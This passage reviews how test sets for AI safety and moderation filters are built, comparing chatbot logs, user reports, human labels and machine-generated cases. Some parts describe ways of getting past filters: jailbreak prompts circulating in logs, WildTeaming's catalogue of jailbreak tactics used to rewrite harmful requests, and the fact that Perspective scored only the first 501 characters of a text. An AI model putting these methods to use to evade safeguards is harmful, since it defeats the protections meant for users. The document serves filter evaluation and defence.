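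For the other collection, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations. The original release has about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. A later release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), includes conversations up to the end of July 2025.

| Log | Period | Size | Share marked harmful | Who or what judged |
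|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| ToxicChat | March–April 2023 | 10,166 prompts | 7.1% of prompts | Researchers, after a Perspective screen |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations | 5% of conversations | OpenAI's filter |
| WildChat | April 2023–April 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | 10.5% of user messages | OpenAI's filter or Detoxify |
| WildChat-4.8M-Full | April 2023–July 2025 | 4,743,336 conversations | 33% of conversations | OpenAI's filter or Detoxify |

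These shares are not comparable, because some count messages and others count whole conversations, and because most of the labels came from filters. In the original WildChat, OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05% of user messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic, so each filter had missed many toxic messages that the other caught. Zheng and colleagues also expected their log to contain more harmful content than OpenAI's filter had found.

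The LMSYS-Chat-1M paper describes a test set of 110 labelled messages from the dataset, most of them toxic ones that an earlier version of OpenAI's filter had missed. The next version of the filter scored an F1 of 0.36 on this set, and GPT-4, acting as a filter, scored 0.71. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI's filter because its own misses make up most of the set. Attacks aimed at one system are unfair to that system in the same way.

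The harmful content in these logs is also unevenly spread across categories. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged in WildChat, while the filter found hate in only 0.14% of all messages and self-harm in 0.05%. A tester who samples flagged messages at random will mostly be testing how a filter handles sexual content.

Zhao and colleagues found that users often pasted in jailbreak prompts that were circulating online, and seven of these account for nearly 10,000 occurrences in the log. The most common appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Unless the tester removes copies first, whether a filter catches a single prompt can noticeably change its score. Keeping the copies makes sense when the aim is to estimate how many real attempts a filter would stop.

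### Who is in them?

WildChat's chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a website mainly for AI developers, and people shared links to it in various Reddit communities. Users did not need an account, and Zhao and colleagues think this may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. English accounts for 53% of messages. About 47% of users' internet addresses were in the United States, Russia and China combined, and no country had more than 22%.

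*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream consumer chatbot, and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active users. Even among people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations and programming 14.5%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for the equivalent group on Copilot. A filter that wrongly blocks violent fiction would therefore produce more false alarms on WildChat than on Copilot.

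Some of WildChat's users were probably programs. From about September 2024, the log has huge spikes of templated prompts for tasks such as translation, and Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out of their main analysis. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of templated prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, revealed other peculiarities, such as a cluster of WildChat requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney.

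Many of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from people testing models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. ToxicChat uses only the first message of each conversation. If visitors to the Vicuna demo behaved the same way during the two weeks ToxicChat covers, the dataset would make toxic prompts look more common than they were across whole conversations.

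### Consent and privacy

Visitors to the LMSYS site consented to publication by accepting its terms of use. WildChat's users consented twice, first on a page of terms and then in a separate window about publishing the data. In both logs, people who would never type something private or incriminating into a public research project are missing or behave differently.

Both projects tried to remove personal information. WildChat also replaced IP addresses with coded versions, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could combine the coded addresses with browser details to link one person's conversations. Users can ask for their conversations to be deleted, but according to *WildChat-4.8M-Full* they must supply the identifier of each conversation or message, so they have to find it in the dataset first.

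Safety precautions limit the logs further. The maintainers removed about 61,000 conversations that OpenAI's filter had flagged for sexual content involving minors, so even the full release cannot be used to test whether another filter catches the same content. They give access to the full release only to people who explain in detail why they need toxic data. The open version, *WildChat-4.8M* (2025), leaves out another 1,543,476 conversations that OpenAI's filter or Detoxify had flagged. Both filters missed any harmful text still in it, so the open version is a good place to look for new kinds of failure, but it cannot show how common harmful prompts were.

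OpenAI did not release its production test set, for privacy and legal reasons. The test set it published with the moderation paper consists of web text and machine-written text, so gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 of 82.9% on that set is not direct evidence of how the model handles live traffic.

### Searching a log for one subject

Although logs are a poor source of rare harms, they can supply thousands of realistic prompts on a narrower subject. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the open version of WildChat for questions about digital security and privacy. After removing duplicates, very long prompts and known jailbreak openings, they had 1.7 million English prompts. Two language models classified each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found 14,727 prompts about security or privacy, just under 0.9% of those searched.

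On a validation set of 500 prompts labelled by two researchers, the models had 98% precision and 86% recall. The researchers had used keywords to find enough relevant prompts for this set, so recall may be lower for prompts that avoid the usual vocabulary. They also read 500 rejected prompts on which the first two models had disagreed and found 48 that belonged in the collection, all similar to prompts already there.

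Kim and colleagues then read 450 of the prompts, 50 from each of nine topics. A third asked for general knowledge, and 11.8% sought help with defence, such as checking whether a website was safe or wasting a scammer's time. Only 6.9% asked for help with attacks or with getting around restrictions. That figure doesn't measure how common harmful security prompts are in WildChat, because the search excluded conversations flagged as toxic and the sample weighted all topics equally.

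The harmless conversations, which make up most of the collection, may be the most useful part for testing a filter because they come from people whom a corpus of attacks leaves out. The collection also includes requests that are hard to judge, such as one that tells the chatbot to act as a security consultant and list browser exploits to review and fix.

Most of these prompts make sense on their own. Kim and colleagues checked 100 conversations by hand and found that only ten of 171 security prompts depended on earlier messages. This may not hold for other subjects or for deliberate misuse, where a user can spread a request over several messages. ToxicChat cannot be used to test this because it includes only first messages.

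### What is missing from the logs?

Logs from the largest services are mostly unavailable. Zheng and colleagues say that commercial developers often keep their logs private because the data are proprietary and valuable to competitors. Lin and colleagues would have preferred prompts from ChatGPT or Google's Bard but had no access to them. Microsoft allowed Hicke and Tomlinson to study Copilot's logs, but the conversations remain private.

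*sharetrawl* (2026) collects 244,484 conversations that users of nine platforms had made public through share links. It includes toxic answers and grows every week. But people choose which conversations to share, and they probably share few that would embarrass or incriminate them.

Logs also contain little information about people who left. After a filter blocks someone's first prompt, they may reword it, and the log will include the new attempt. They may instead switch to a less restrictive service, where the company can't log their prompts. If a filter drives away the most determined abusers, harmful prompts become rarer in that company's log even though those people are still abusing chatbots elsewhere.

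New users can also change the mix of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users mostly kept their habits, but newcomers behaved differently. Over six months in 2024, the share of conversations asking Copilot to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, so a representative sample may become outdated within months.

The answers in a log go out of date faster than the prompts. In WildChat, filters flagged a much smaller share of chatbot answers after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023, and Kim and colleagues discarded the logged answers because the models that wrote them were out of date. Someone testing a filter that checks answers can reuse the old prompts but needs new answers from a current model.

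A log also cannot contain an attack that nobody has tried. *sharetrawl* estimates that public logs lag live traffic by six to twelve months. By December 2026, the newest conversations in WildChat-4.8M were sixteen months old, so the dataset lacked any jailbreak or slur that first appeared during those sixteen months.

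## What do user reports and human checking add?

A user report shows that somebody read a text and objected to it, which a log alone cannot show. Reports can also come in quickly. In *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015), Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues found that users of Yahoo Answers, a website where people answered one another's questions, reported within ten minutes half of the posts that proved abusive. A moderator's verdict on a report can then serve as a label for testing a filter. But a lot of abuse goes unreported, and this is probably more common with misuse of chatbots than with abuse between people.

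### How does a complaint become a test item?

When a player in an online game types a misspelled slur at a teammate, the message can reach a test set only if someone reports it, a moderator upholds the report, someone labels the message itself, and a tester selects it. Each step removes a non-random share of messages.

Most people who witness toxic behavior don't report it. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) covers 10.9 million reports from 6 million matches of League of Legends, a team game usually played by ten people. That is about 1.8 reports per match, even though the data exclude matches with no reports. Players reported more when someone in the match asked them to, so the number of reports depends partly on these requests.

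People also report for mixed reasons. Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, surveyed 98 players who had used reporting systems and interviewed 19. On a five-point scale, players rated preventing future toxic behaviour as a motive at 4.62 on average, and personal satisfaction or closure at 3.10. But revenge came up often in the interviews, especially after a lost match. Effort mattered too, and one player said she would report almost nobody if she had to fill in a website form.

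What a user report records depends on the design of the form. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) describes how Instagram makes users choose which rule a post broke, while YouTube gives them a box to explain their reasons. A category chosen by an angry user is a useful clue for a moderator, but it is not reliable enough to use as a label.

Chat data from Ubisoft's shooter Rainbow Six Siege gives some idea of how much user reports miss. In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) ran their classifier, ToxBuster, on a week of the game's chat. Other players had reported 5.47% of players for their chat. At a threshold that gave 90% precision in testing, the classifier flagged 29.5% of players, and about 85% of those had no chat report.

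Not all of them had deserved a report and avoided one. At that threshold, the classifier caught 67% of spam but only 14% of hate and harassment, so many flags were probably for spam. The game also let players give only one reason per report, so someone who both insulted and sabotaged a team would often appear in the records only for sabotage. Yahoo Answers provides evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. About 40% of the users it suspended had never been reported.

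The most interesting reports for a tester may be those where the filter found nothing. The ToxBuster classifier flagged no chat from 18% of the players reported for chat. Some of those reports were surely unfair, but others may point to abuse that the classifier could not recognise.

### From a moderator's decision to a label

Moderators do not necessarily review every report. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) describes a common system in which a game company acts only after a player has received a certain number of reports. League of Legends had a version called the Tribunal, in which experienced players reviewed a player's case only after more than a few hundred reports. This selects persistent offenders, so a player who made one serious threat and then left would never appear in the reviewed cases.

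The Tribunal's reviewers pardoned the accused player in 26% of cases. Each case combined up to five matches and ended in a single verdict, so reviewers could find a player guilty even if one of the reports was baseless. The share of valid reports therefore can't be calculated from the pardon rate.

Yahoo's inspectors checked reports one by one, but Kayes and colleagues give a correlation instead of the share of reports upheld. The number of reports each user made correlated strongly with the number that inspectors upheld (0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers). This can't establish their conclusion that a report was very likely to be right, because the correlation would be perfect whether inspectors upheld nine in ten of every user's reports or one in ten.

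A verdict on a player also doesn't identify which line was abusive. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using reports only to help choose matches. They favoured matches with a lot of chat or at least one reported player, and three annotators then labelled every line. Of 95,612 lines from Rainbow Six Siege, 32% were toxic, and over a third of the toxic lines were spam. These labels are far more useful than a list of banned players, but because of how the matches were chosen, the 32% doesn't measure how common toxic chat is in the game.

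Existing filters missed most of the toxic lines in this dataset. Perspective caught 24% of them, Detoxify caught 30%, and the keyword filter Cleanspeak caught 29%. ToxBuster's reported recall of 84% is an average that includes the harmless lines, which make up two-thirds of the data. Its recall was 56% for hate and harassment, and 23% for threats.

Turning a reported line into a test item can also remove the context that made it abusive. The lines averaged 3.2 words. ToxBuster's F1 score rose from 77.4 to 81.7 when its input also included the earlier chat visible to the player. The Tribunal's reviewers had the full chat log, so a tester who gives a filter one line from such a case is comparing its result with a verdict based on much more information. A better test item would include the preceding messages.

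The target of a new slur may recognise and report it, but a moderator who has never seen it may reject the report. A test set built only from upheld reports would then lack the wording that filters are likely to miss. Keeping some rejected reports and having people who know the community's language review them would recover some of this wording.

### Can people game the reports?

Some users misuse reporting tools. One game player told Yin and colleagues that he used to report people for fun after losing, and another called reporting "kind of a joke" because a few friends could do it together without evidence. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people flag social media posts, cites a larger case documented by Zhao and Chen, in which fans of Chinese celebrities on the social network Weibo publicly organised mass reports to get critical posts taken down.

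These accounts show that coordinated false reporting happens, but not how common it is. That is enough to make complaint counts a poor substitute for human review, since fifty reports from one fan group are not fifty independent judgements. Counts can mislead even without a campaign. On Yahoo Answers, people who posted more also received more upheld reports, and only about half of the most-reported 1% of users lost their accounts.

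False reports can be useful once a reviewer has rejected them. For example, if hundreds of fans report a harsh but legitimate criticism of a singer, the criticism is a good harmless test item because it resembles abuse closely enough for people to claim it is abuse. Few corpora contain many real texts of this kind.

### Who would report a chatbot for obeying?

Other people see abuse in a game or on a social network, usually including the person it targets, but normally only the person who asked for a chatbot's answer reads it. Someone who asks for a cruel message about a classmate and gets one has no reason to report it, and the classmate never sees the conversation. Reports made inside a chatbot should therefore over-represent answers that upset or misled the user and harmless requests that the chatbot refused. If so, a test set built from them would contain little successful misuse.

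The closest public evidence comes from chatbot failures that people publicised. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They found 68 harmful conversations with enough text preserved to use, and wrote a corrected version of each with help from GPT-4o. They blamed 76% of incidents on flaws in the model, 9% on other technical faults and only 15% on deliberate abuse by the user. Misinformation was the most common problem, at more than a third of incidents.

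This fits the first half of the argument, though the evidence is indirect. Journalists and social media users choose incidents for their news value, and Le Jeune and colleagues included only failures that could harm the company running the chatbot. Their categories do not include wrongful refusals, so the collection can't be used to test the part of the argument about them.

The 15% also point to an exception. People who trick a company's chatbot into swearing or promising free products may gladly post a screenshot to embarrass the company, while someone who got help with a real crime has good reason to keep quiet. Publicised misuse is therefore likely to be funnier and less dangerous than misuse in general.

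Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether filters would have stopped the failures. The results for some of the systems, out of 68 harmful and 68 corrected conversations, were:

| Filter | Harmful conversations caught | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
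| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with RealHarm's categories | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, with RealHarm's categories | 61 | 5 |

The paper's false positive rates do not match these counts. Each printed rate is the share of flagged conversations that were harmless, or one minus precision. LLM Guard's printed rate is 40%, but it wrongly flagged 35 of 68 corrected conversations, or 51%.

Most of these filters were not designed to catch false statements or rudeness to customers, which partly explains their low scores. The general-purpose models also had an advantage, because they received the dataset's own categories as their policy. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. It is mainly useful for showing testers which kinds of failure a standard list of harms leaves out.

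### What does "human-verified" mean?

Dataset descriptions use "human-verified" for at least three different things.

Human checking can mean that a moderator upheld a report. The moderator was deciding whether to delete a post or punish someone, often quickly and under rules the platform may have changed since. These decisions are good evidence of what a platform enforced but weaker evidence about a particular sentence, and they don't cover texts that nobody reported.

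Human checking can mean that trained annotators labelled each text, as in Ubisoft's chat data or the hate-speech project with 20 testers. Several people usually read each text, so a researcher can measure how often they agree. The texts may come from anywhere, including a language model, because human checking means only that people judged them.

Human-checked data can also refer to closed holdings of illegal material that specialist organisations have confirmed. Ordinary testers cannot create substitutes because, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains, US law forbids red-teaming models with child sexual abuse material, even if it is simulated. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to data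 from past cases for an image classifier released in November 2026.

OpenAI's (2026) model card for this classifier covers offline and online evaluation separately. Offline tests use a fixed collection with known labels, so they can measure both precision and recall. In live use, reviewers normally check only what the classifier flags, which gives precision but leaves the number of misses unknown.

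The two precision figures can also differ widely. For example, a classifier might catch 85% of abusive images and wrongly flag one harmless image in 1,000. Its precision would be 99.9% on a collection that is half abusive, but only about 8% on a service where one image in 10,000 is abusive.

OpenAI described its live results mainly by comparison with its previous tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, on user uploads, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. That would nearly double precision, whatever it was before. At fal, a partner company, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That figure covers only fal's uploads at one confidence level, so results at other companies may differ.

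### What happens when a machine supplies the labels?

Human checking is slow and expensive, so researchers have often labelled data with a filter instead. They relied most heavily on Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers had used Perspective to label datasets, remove toxic text from language models' training data, and grade the models' answers.

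RealToxicityPrompts shows the danger of relying on labels from a classifier that changes. It is a large set of sentence openings for testing whether a language model will continue them offensively. Its toxicity labels came from Perspective, which Jigsaw retrained from time to time without giving users a fixed version to cite. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the set with a later version in 2023, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

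These figures imply that the old version had marked about 20,000 prompts as toxic. A filter that flagged exactly those prompts would have perfect precision and recall under the old labels, but about 50% precision and about 98% recall under the new ones. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite.

The comparison doesn't show which version was closer to human judgement. To find out, people would have to read a sample of the prompts whose labels changed. Using the same version throughout would have kept the results comparable, but it would also have preserved any mistakes in the labels.

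Those mistakes are hard to notice when researchers use the same tool at several stages. Suppose Perspective misses a certain kind of veiled insult. Researchers use its scores to train a new filter, which learns to let such insults through. If they then test that filter on texts that Perspective labelled, every missed insult counts as a correct decision. A better filter that caught the insults would score lower, because those catches would count as false alarms.

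Hartmann and colleagues also found problems with the original human labels. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its instructions to annotators required only one of these two features. A rude joke that nobody would leave over could therefore be labeled toxic in the training data even though it didn't meet the published definition.

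Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Many comments are shorter than that, but jailbreaks are often longer, and a harmful request placed after a long introduction would not affect the score. This matters for ToxicChat, which used low Perspective scores to decide which prompts to mark as harmless without anyone reading them.

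Perspective's influence will continue after the tool is gone. Detoxify, which supplied some of WildChat's toxicity labels, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect much the same idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still examine them. They recommend using these scores only for historical comparison and using human labels for new tests where possible. They acknowledge that Perspective looks especially bad partly because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own tools.

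### How far can you trust human labels?

People are better judges than a drifting filter, but they can still be unsure how a policy applies. Ubisoft's annotators often found it hard to choose between hate and harassment, threats and other offensive text. When Yang and colleagues reread 100 of ToxBuster's apparent false alarms, they judged only 25 clearly harmless. Another 42 contained sexual remarks unrelated to the game, 21 mentioned racial groups in debatable ways, and 12 used racial terms that seemed toxic in context. The researchers had an interest in excusing their own classifier, but their review still suggests that many of its apparent errors were disagreements about the rules.

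The annotators also disagreed. Fleiss's kappa was 0.54 for Rainbow Six Siege and 0.47 for another game, For Honor, roughly in line with the more realistic rounds of the adversarial hate-speech project. The majority decided each label, and a tie went to the most serious category. If one annotator chose hate, another chose insult and the third saw nothing wrong, the line was labeled hate. For rare categories such as threats, which had 618 of the 95,612 lines, a few ties could noticeably change the test.

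A single final label hides disagreement among annotators. It is better to keep every annotator's vote and report a filter's results separately for unanimous and disputed texts, since a miss matters more when everyone agreed on the label.

Disagreement can also depend on who the annotators are. Kwak and colleagues found significant differences over what counted as toxic between players who had experienced bad behaviour and neutral reviewers, and between players from different regions. Hartmann and colleagues cite further evidence that annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect their decisions in borderline cases. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders could measure biases like this but couldn't trace their source, because Perspective's documentation didn't describe its annotators.

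Half of Ubisoft's annotators identified with at least one marginalised group, though the company had trouble recruiting women. A mixed group is more likely to include someone who recognises an insult aimed at a particular community. With majority voting, however, two annotators who don't know a new slur will outvote the one who does, which is another reason to keep the individual votes. Publishing details about annotators would help others interpret the labels, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that it also puts more personal data at risk.

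Reading abuse for hours can harm people. Yang and colleagues warned their annotators about the content and let them work at their own pace over a long period and take as many breaks as they needed. Rodriguez and colleagues note that classifiers can help protect investigators from the mental health risks of seeing large amounts of traumatic material. This is a good reason to let machines sort texts before people read them, even if people make the final decisions. Annotators would still need to read a small random sample of what the filters passed.

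## How far can machine-generated test cases stand in for human ones?

A language model can write a hundred threats against a minority in minutes, while labellers reading random prompts might need thousands of hours to find as many. It can also write the same number of cases for every group and category, so machine-generated cases are good for checking whether a filter treats one group or phrasing differently from another. They are weaker evidence of how much real abuse a filter would catch, because models reuse the same words and the texts they write don't always match their labels.

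Machine-generated test cases are already common. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Templates produced 26. Of the 102 released from 2023 onwards, language models wrote 21 in full. About half of the 144 were written by hand, but mostly by the researchers themselves, and very few datasets contain natural conversations with chatbots. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their content from older ones, so a flaw in one can spread to others.

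### Filling in templates

The hate-speech project with 20 testers used a test called *HateCheck*, which consists mainly of filled-in templates. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) began with 59 things a hate classifier should be able to handle, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept the 29 for which they could write short English texts with a clear label. Eighteen of the tests contain hate, such as threats or insults phrased as questions. The other eleven contain text that only resembles hate, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die, or a quotation of abuse by someone objecting to it.

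A program generated 3,495 texts by filling 460 templates with slurs or the names of seven groups, and the researchers wrote another 406 individually. They labeled each template or text as they wrote it, and five trained annotators then checked every case. At least four of the five agreed with the label for all but 22 texts. To keep the number of tests equal across groups, the researchers removed those 22 and every other text from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

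Because many of the sentences differ only in the group's name, a difference in accuracy between groups must come from the name. One classifier trained on tweets correctly classified 35% of these texts when they concerned women, and 69% to 74% when they concerned any of the other six groups. This effect would be hard to isolate in a sample of real posts, because people abuse different groups in different words. The tests also measure false positives. In December 2020, Perspective caught 90% of the hateful texts but passed only 48% of the non-hateful ones, and only 4% of those that negated a hateful statement.

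The texts are short, averaging about nine words, and they are not fully independent. Each template produced seven or eight texts, so a filter that misreads one sentence pattern may fail on all the texts built from it. The near-perfect agreement among annotators (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.93) came partly from leaving out difficult material. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

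Testers of chatbot filters need to check what the labels mean. HateCheck labels "I will hurt you" non-hateful because it threatens an individual rather than a protected group. A filter meant to block all threats should flag it, but the test would count that as an error.

### Asking a model for examples

In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) replaced HateCheck's templates with requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They covered 24 of the 29 tests, omitting the five on altered spelling, and requested 40 messages for each combination of test and target group. Each message was labeled according to the request, so anything GPT-3.5 wrote when asked for hate counted as hateful unless a later check removed it.

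A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, did that check. For a message meant to insult a group without swearing, for instance, the model judged whether it contained obscene language, whether it was derogatory and whether it was about the group. Messages were removed if any of these results didn't match what was intended, which left 4,731 of the original 5,874.

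Crowd workers rated 951 of the original messages, most of them about transgender people. Their ratings matched the intended label for 91.5% of these messages and 92.7% of those that passed the automatic check, so the check barely improved the labels. It did more to remove messages that tested the wrong thing, raising the share that an expert judged to fit their test from 83% to 89%.

GPT-3.5 did worst on tests that required a word with two meanings. When asked for an innocent use of a word that is also a slur for transgender people, it produced a sentence wishing the reader "a transparent and fulfilling day". Another published example calls for the eradication of heterosexuals but is labelled "non-hateful" because the model had been told to write abuse of an unprotected group, such as a profession. That label is wrong because HateCheck's definition of hate includes abuse based on sexual orientation.

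GPT-3.5's texts were more varied than HateCheck's templates and exposed different faults. HateBERT, a classifier, was clearly less accurate on GPT-3.5's version in ten of the 13 hateful tests, by as much as 30 percentage points, largely because GPT-3.5 often implied hate without slurs or swearing. HateCheck's version was harder in seven of the 11 non-hateful tests. Jin and colleagues also found GPT-3.5's messages more natural, but they measured this by how well another language model could predict the words. Machine-written text tends to do well on that measure, and real online abuse is often much less predictable.

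Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write 60,000 hateful texts about more than 300 targets in six styles, including threats, stereotypes and irony. For 600 of these texts, the model then wrote social media posts in the voices of 19 invented people, each with an age, religion, job and other characteristics. Some agreed with the hateful text, while others argued against it and so supplied harmless posts on the same subject.

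Each text's label again came from the request used to generate it, and GPT-4 Turbo refined its own output. People checked 100 texts and found 98.3% correct. With two errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate could be as high as 7%, or about 4,200 of the 60,000 texts. The sample also leaves most of the roughly 1,800 combinations of target and style unchecked.

Such a large, even set makes it possible to compare styles. Three older OpenAI models recognised between 94% and 99% of the hateful texts in five styles, but only about 80% of the ironic ones. Some of that gap may come from ironic texts that were not clearly hateful. The persona posts were harder to classify than texts written without personas, especially for small models, but the posts may partly reflect the generator's stereotypes. Kumar and colleagues found that some models wrote disproportionately hateful posts when playing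 people from particular cultures.

### Rewriting known examples

A tester can also start with a text that already has a reliable label and have a model reword it. The SafetyPrompts review describes a small set of expert-written cyberattack instructions that researchers expanded to 1,000 prompts with a Llama model. The new versions usually keep the original's label, but rewording can remove the harm and make the label wrong.

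In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) altered hateful texts until filters stopped flagging them. When they reread ten paraphrases that had got past Perspective, they found that five no longer targeted the original group and four were no longer hateful. Ten texts are too few for a reliable rate, but they show how a test can count a filter's correct decisions as misses. Becker and colleagues suspect that the paraphrasing model's safety training softened the texts.

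*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) started from a public collection of documented AI incidents. A model wrote new harmful prompts based on these incidents and varied their wording, while the incident records supplied independent grounds for the labels. Each prompt had to stay on the subject, have a label that followed from the source, and receive a high enough quality rating from another model. The program then removed near-copies.

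Deniz and colleagues can generate new prompts for every test, which guards against contamination. New prompts can also reveal differences that older tests miss, since average scores on some of those tests have reached 99%, leaving almost nothing to compare. On the new prompts, the smallest Gemma 3 model behaved safely 93.8% of the time and the largest 85.5%. That gap of about eight points was only one point on the fixed tests. These figures measure refusals by models rather than decisions by safety filters. Deniz and colleagues also favoured prompts on which models disagreed, so the percentages do not estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

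### Recombining what real users tried

In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the research institute Ai2 combined machine writing with real chatbot logs. They took conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which OpenAI's filter had flagged the prompt or the answer. They gave the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept about 16,850 that produced an answer Llama Guard classified as harmful. The researchers read some 200 of these and described 35 tactics for getting around a model's safeguards. They then used GPT-4 to search the rest for more tactics, and the list grew to about 5,700 after they merged duplicates.

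A language model makes each new test prompt by rewriting a plain harmful request using a few tactics from the list. The new prompt keeps the plain request's label. Two small classifiers discard prompts that have drifted from the subject or are no longer harmful, which addresses the problem Becker and colleagues found with paraphrases.

The main benefit is variety. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming found at least one successful attack for 80% of requests, and PAIR, an earlier automated method, found one for 79%. When given 30 tries to find one, two, three, four or five different successful attacks, WildTeaming succeeded 60% of the time and PAIR 45%, averaged over the five targets.

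How the researchers selected conversations limits what we can learn about filters from the prompts. A disguised request could enter the collection only if OpenAI's filter had flagged the prompt or its answer and Llama Guard had classified the new answer as harmful. Including prompts whose answers were flagged helped, since a well-disguised prompt can still lead to an openly harmful answer. But tactics that completely evaded either filter are missing, so the collection is least suited to testing those two filters.

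Ai2 also used the method to write harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, which testers can use to look for false alarms. For its own filter test, WildGuardTest, Ai2 had people annotate all 5,299 items instead of relying on inherited labels (Dziri, 2024, *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*).

### What OpenAI's early experiments showed

OpenAI's 2022 experiments used text from GPT-3 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the difference between careful and careless generation. An early version of the company's filter classed "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a "black blanket", which made it harmless. These templates produced the 69,000 synthetic examples that raised average precision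 on hate from 0.42 to 0.55. Markov and colleagues think the pairs taught the classifier that neither a group's name nor an insulting word is enough to make a sentence hateful.

Markov and colleagues also generated about twice as many examples as their existing labelled training set contained and took the labels from the prompts, much as Jin and colleagues later did. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that the noisy labels were the cause, and point out that earlier studies reporting benefits from synthetic data had mostly started with very few real labels.

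Both experiments concerned training, and a corpus that improves a classifier is not necessarily a fair test of one. The paired sentences can also be used for testing, where they work like the perturbations in the hate-speech project. A classifier can often learn despite some wrong labels, but in a test every wrong label penalizes a filter that classifies the text correctly. If 7% of labels are wrong, a perfect filter scores 93%. Generating more texts with the same error rate only makes the misleading score look more precise.

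### Are machine-written texts easier for filters?

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, tested filters on machine-generated and human-written text. Existing filters averaged a macro F1 of 0.92 on GPT-HateCheck, which is machine-generated. On test texts from ten merged collections of human writing, OpenAI's filter scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74. They concluded that developers had probably fitted their filters too closely to synthetic data.

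Their other results complicate that explanation. These are macro F1 scores for the two filters and for SafePhi, a filter that Machlovi and colleagues trained on the merged human data:

| Test set | Written by | Llama Guard | OpenAI | SafePhi |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merged collections | People | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| TweetEval, hate | People | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| OLID, offensive posts | People | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
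| OffensiveLang, implied offence | A language model | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

OffensiveLang is synthetic, yet it was harder for all three filters than the merged human data. How openly a text expresses its harm may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. SafePhi scored 0.89 on texts much like those it had trained on, but did far worse on human writing from other sources, so human data alone did not make it reliable.

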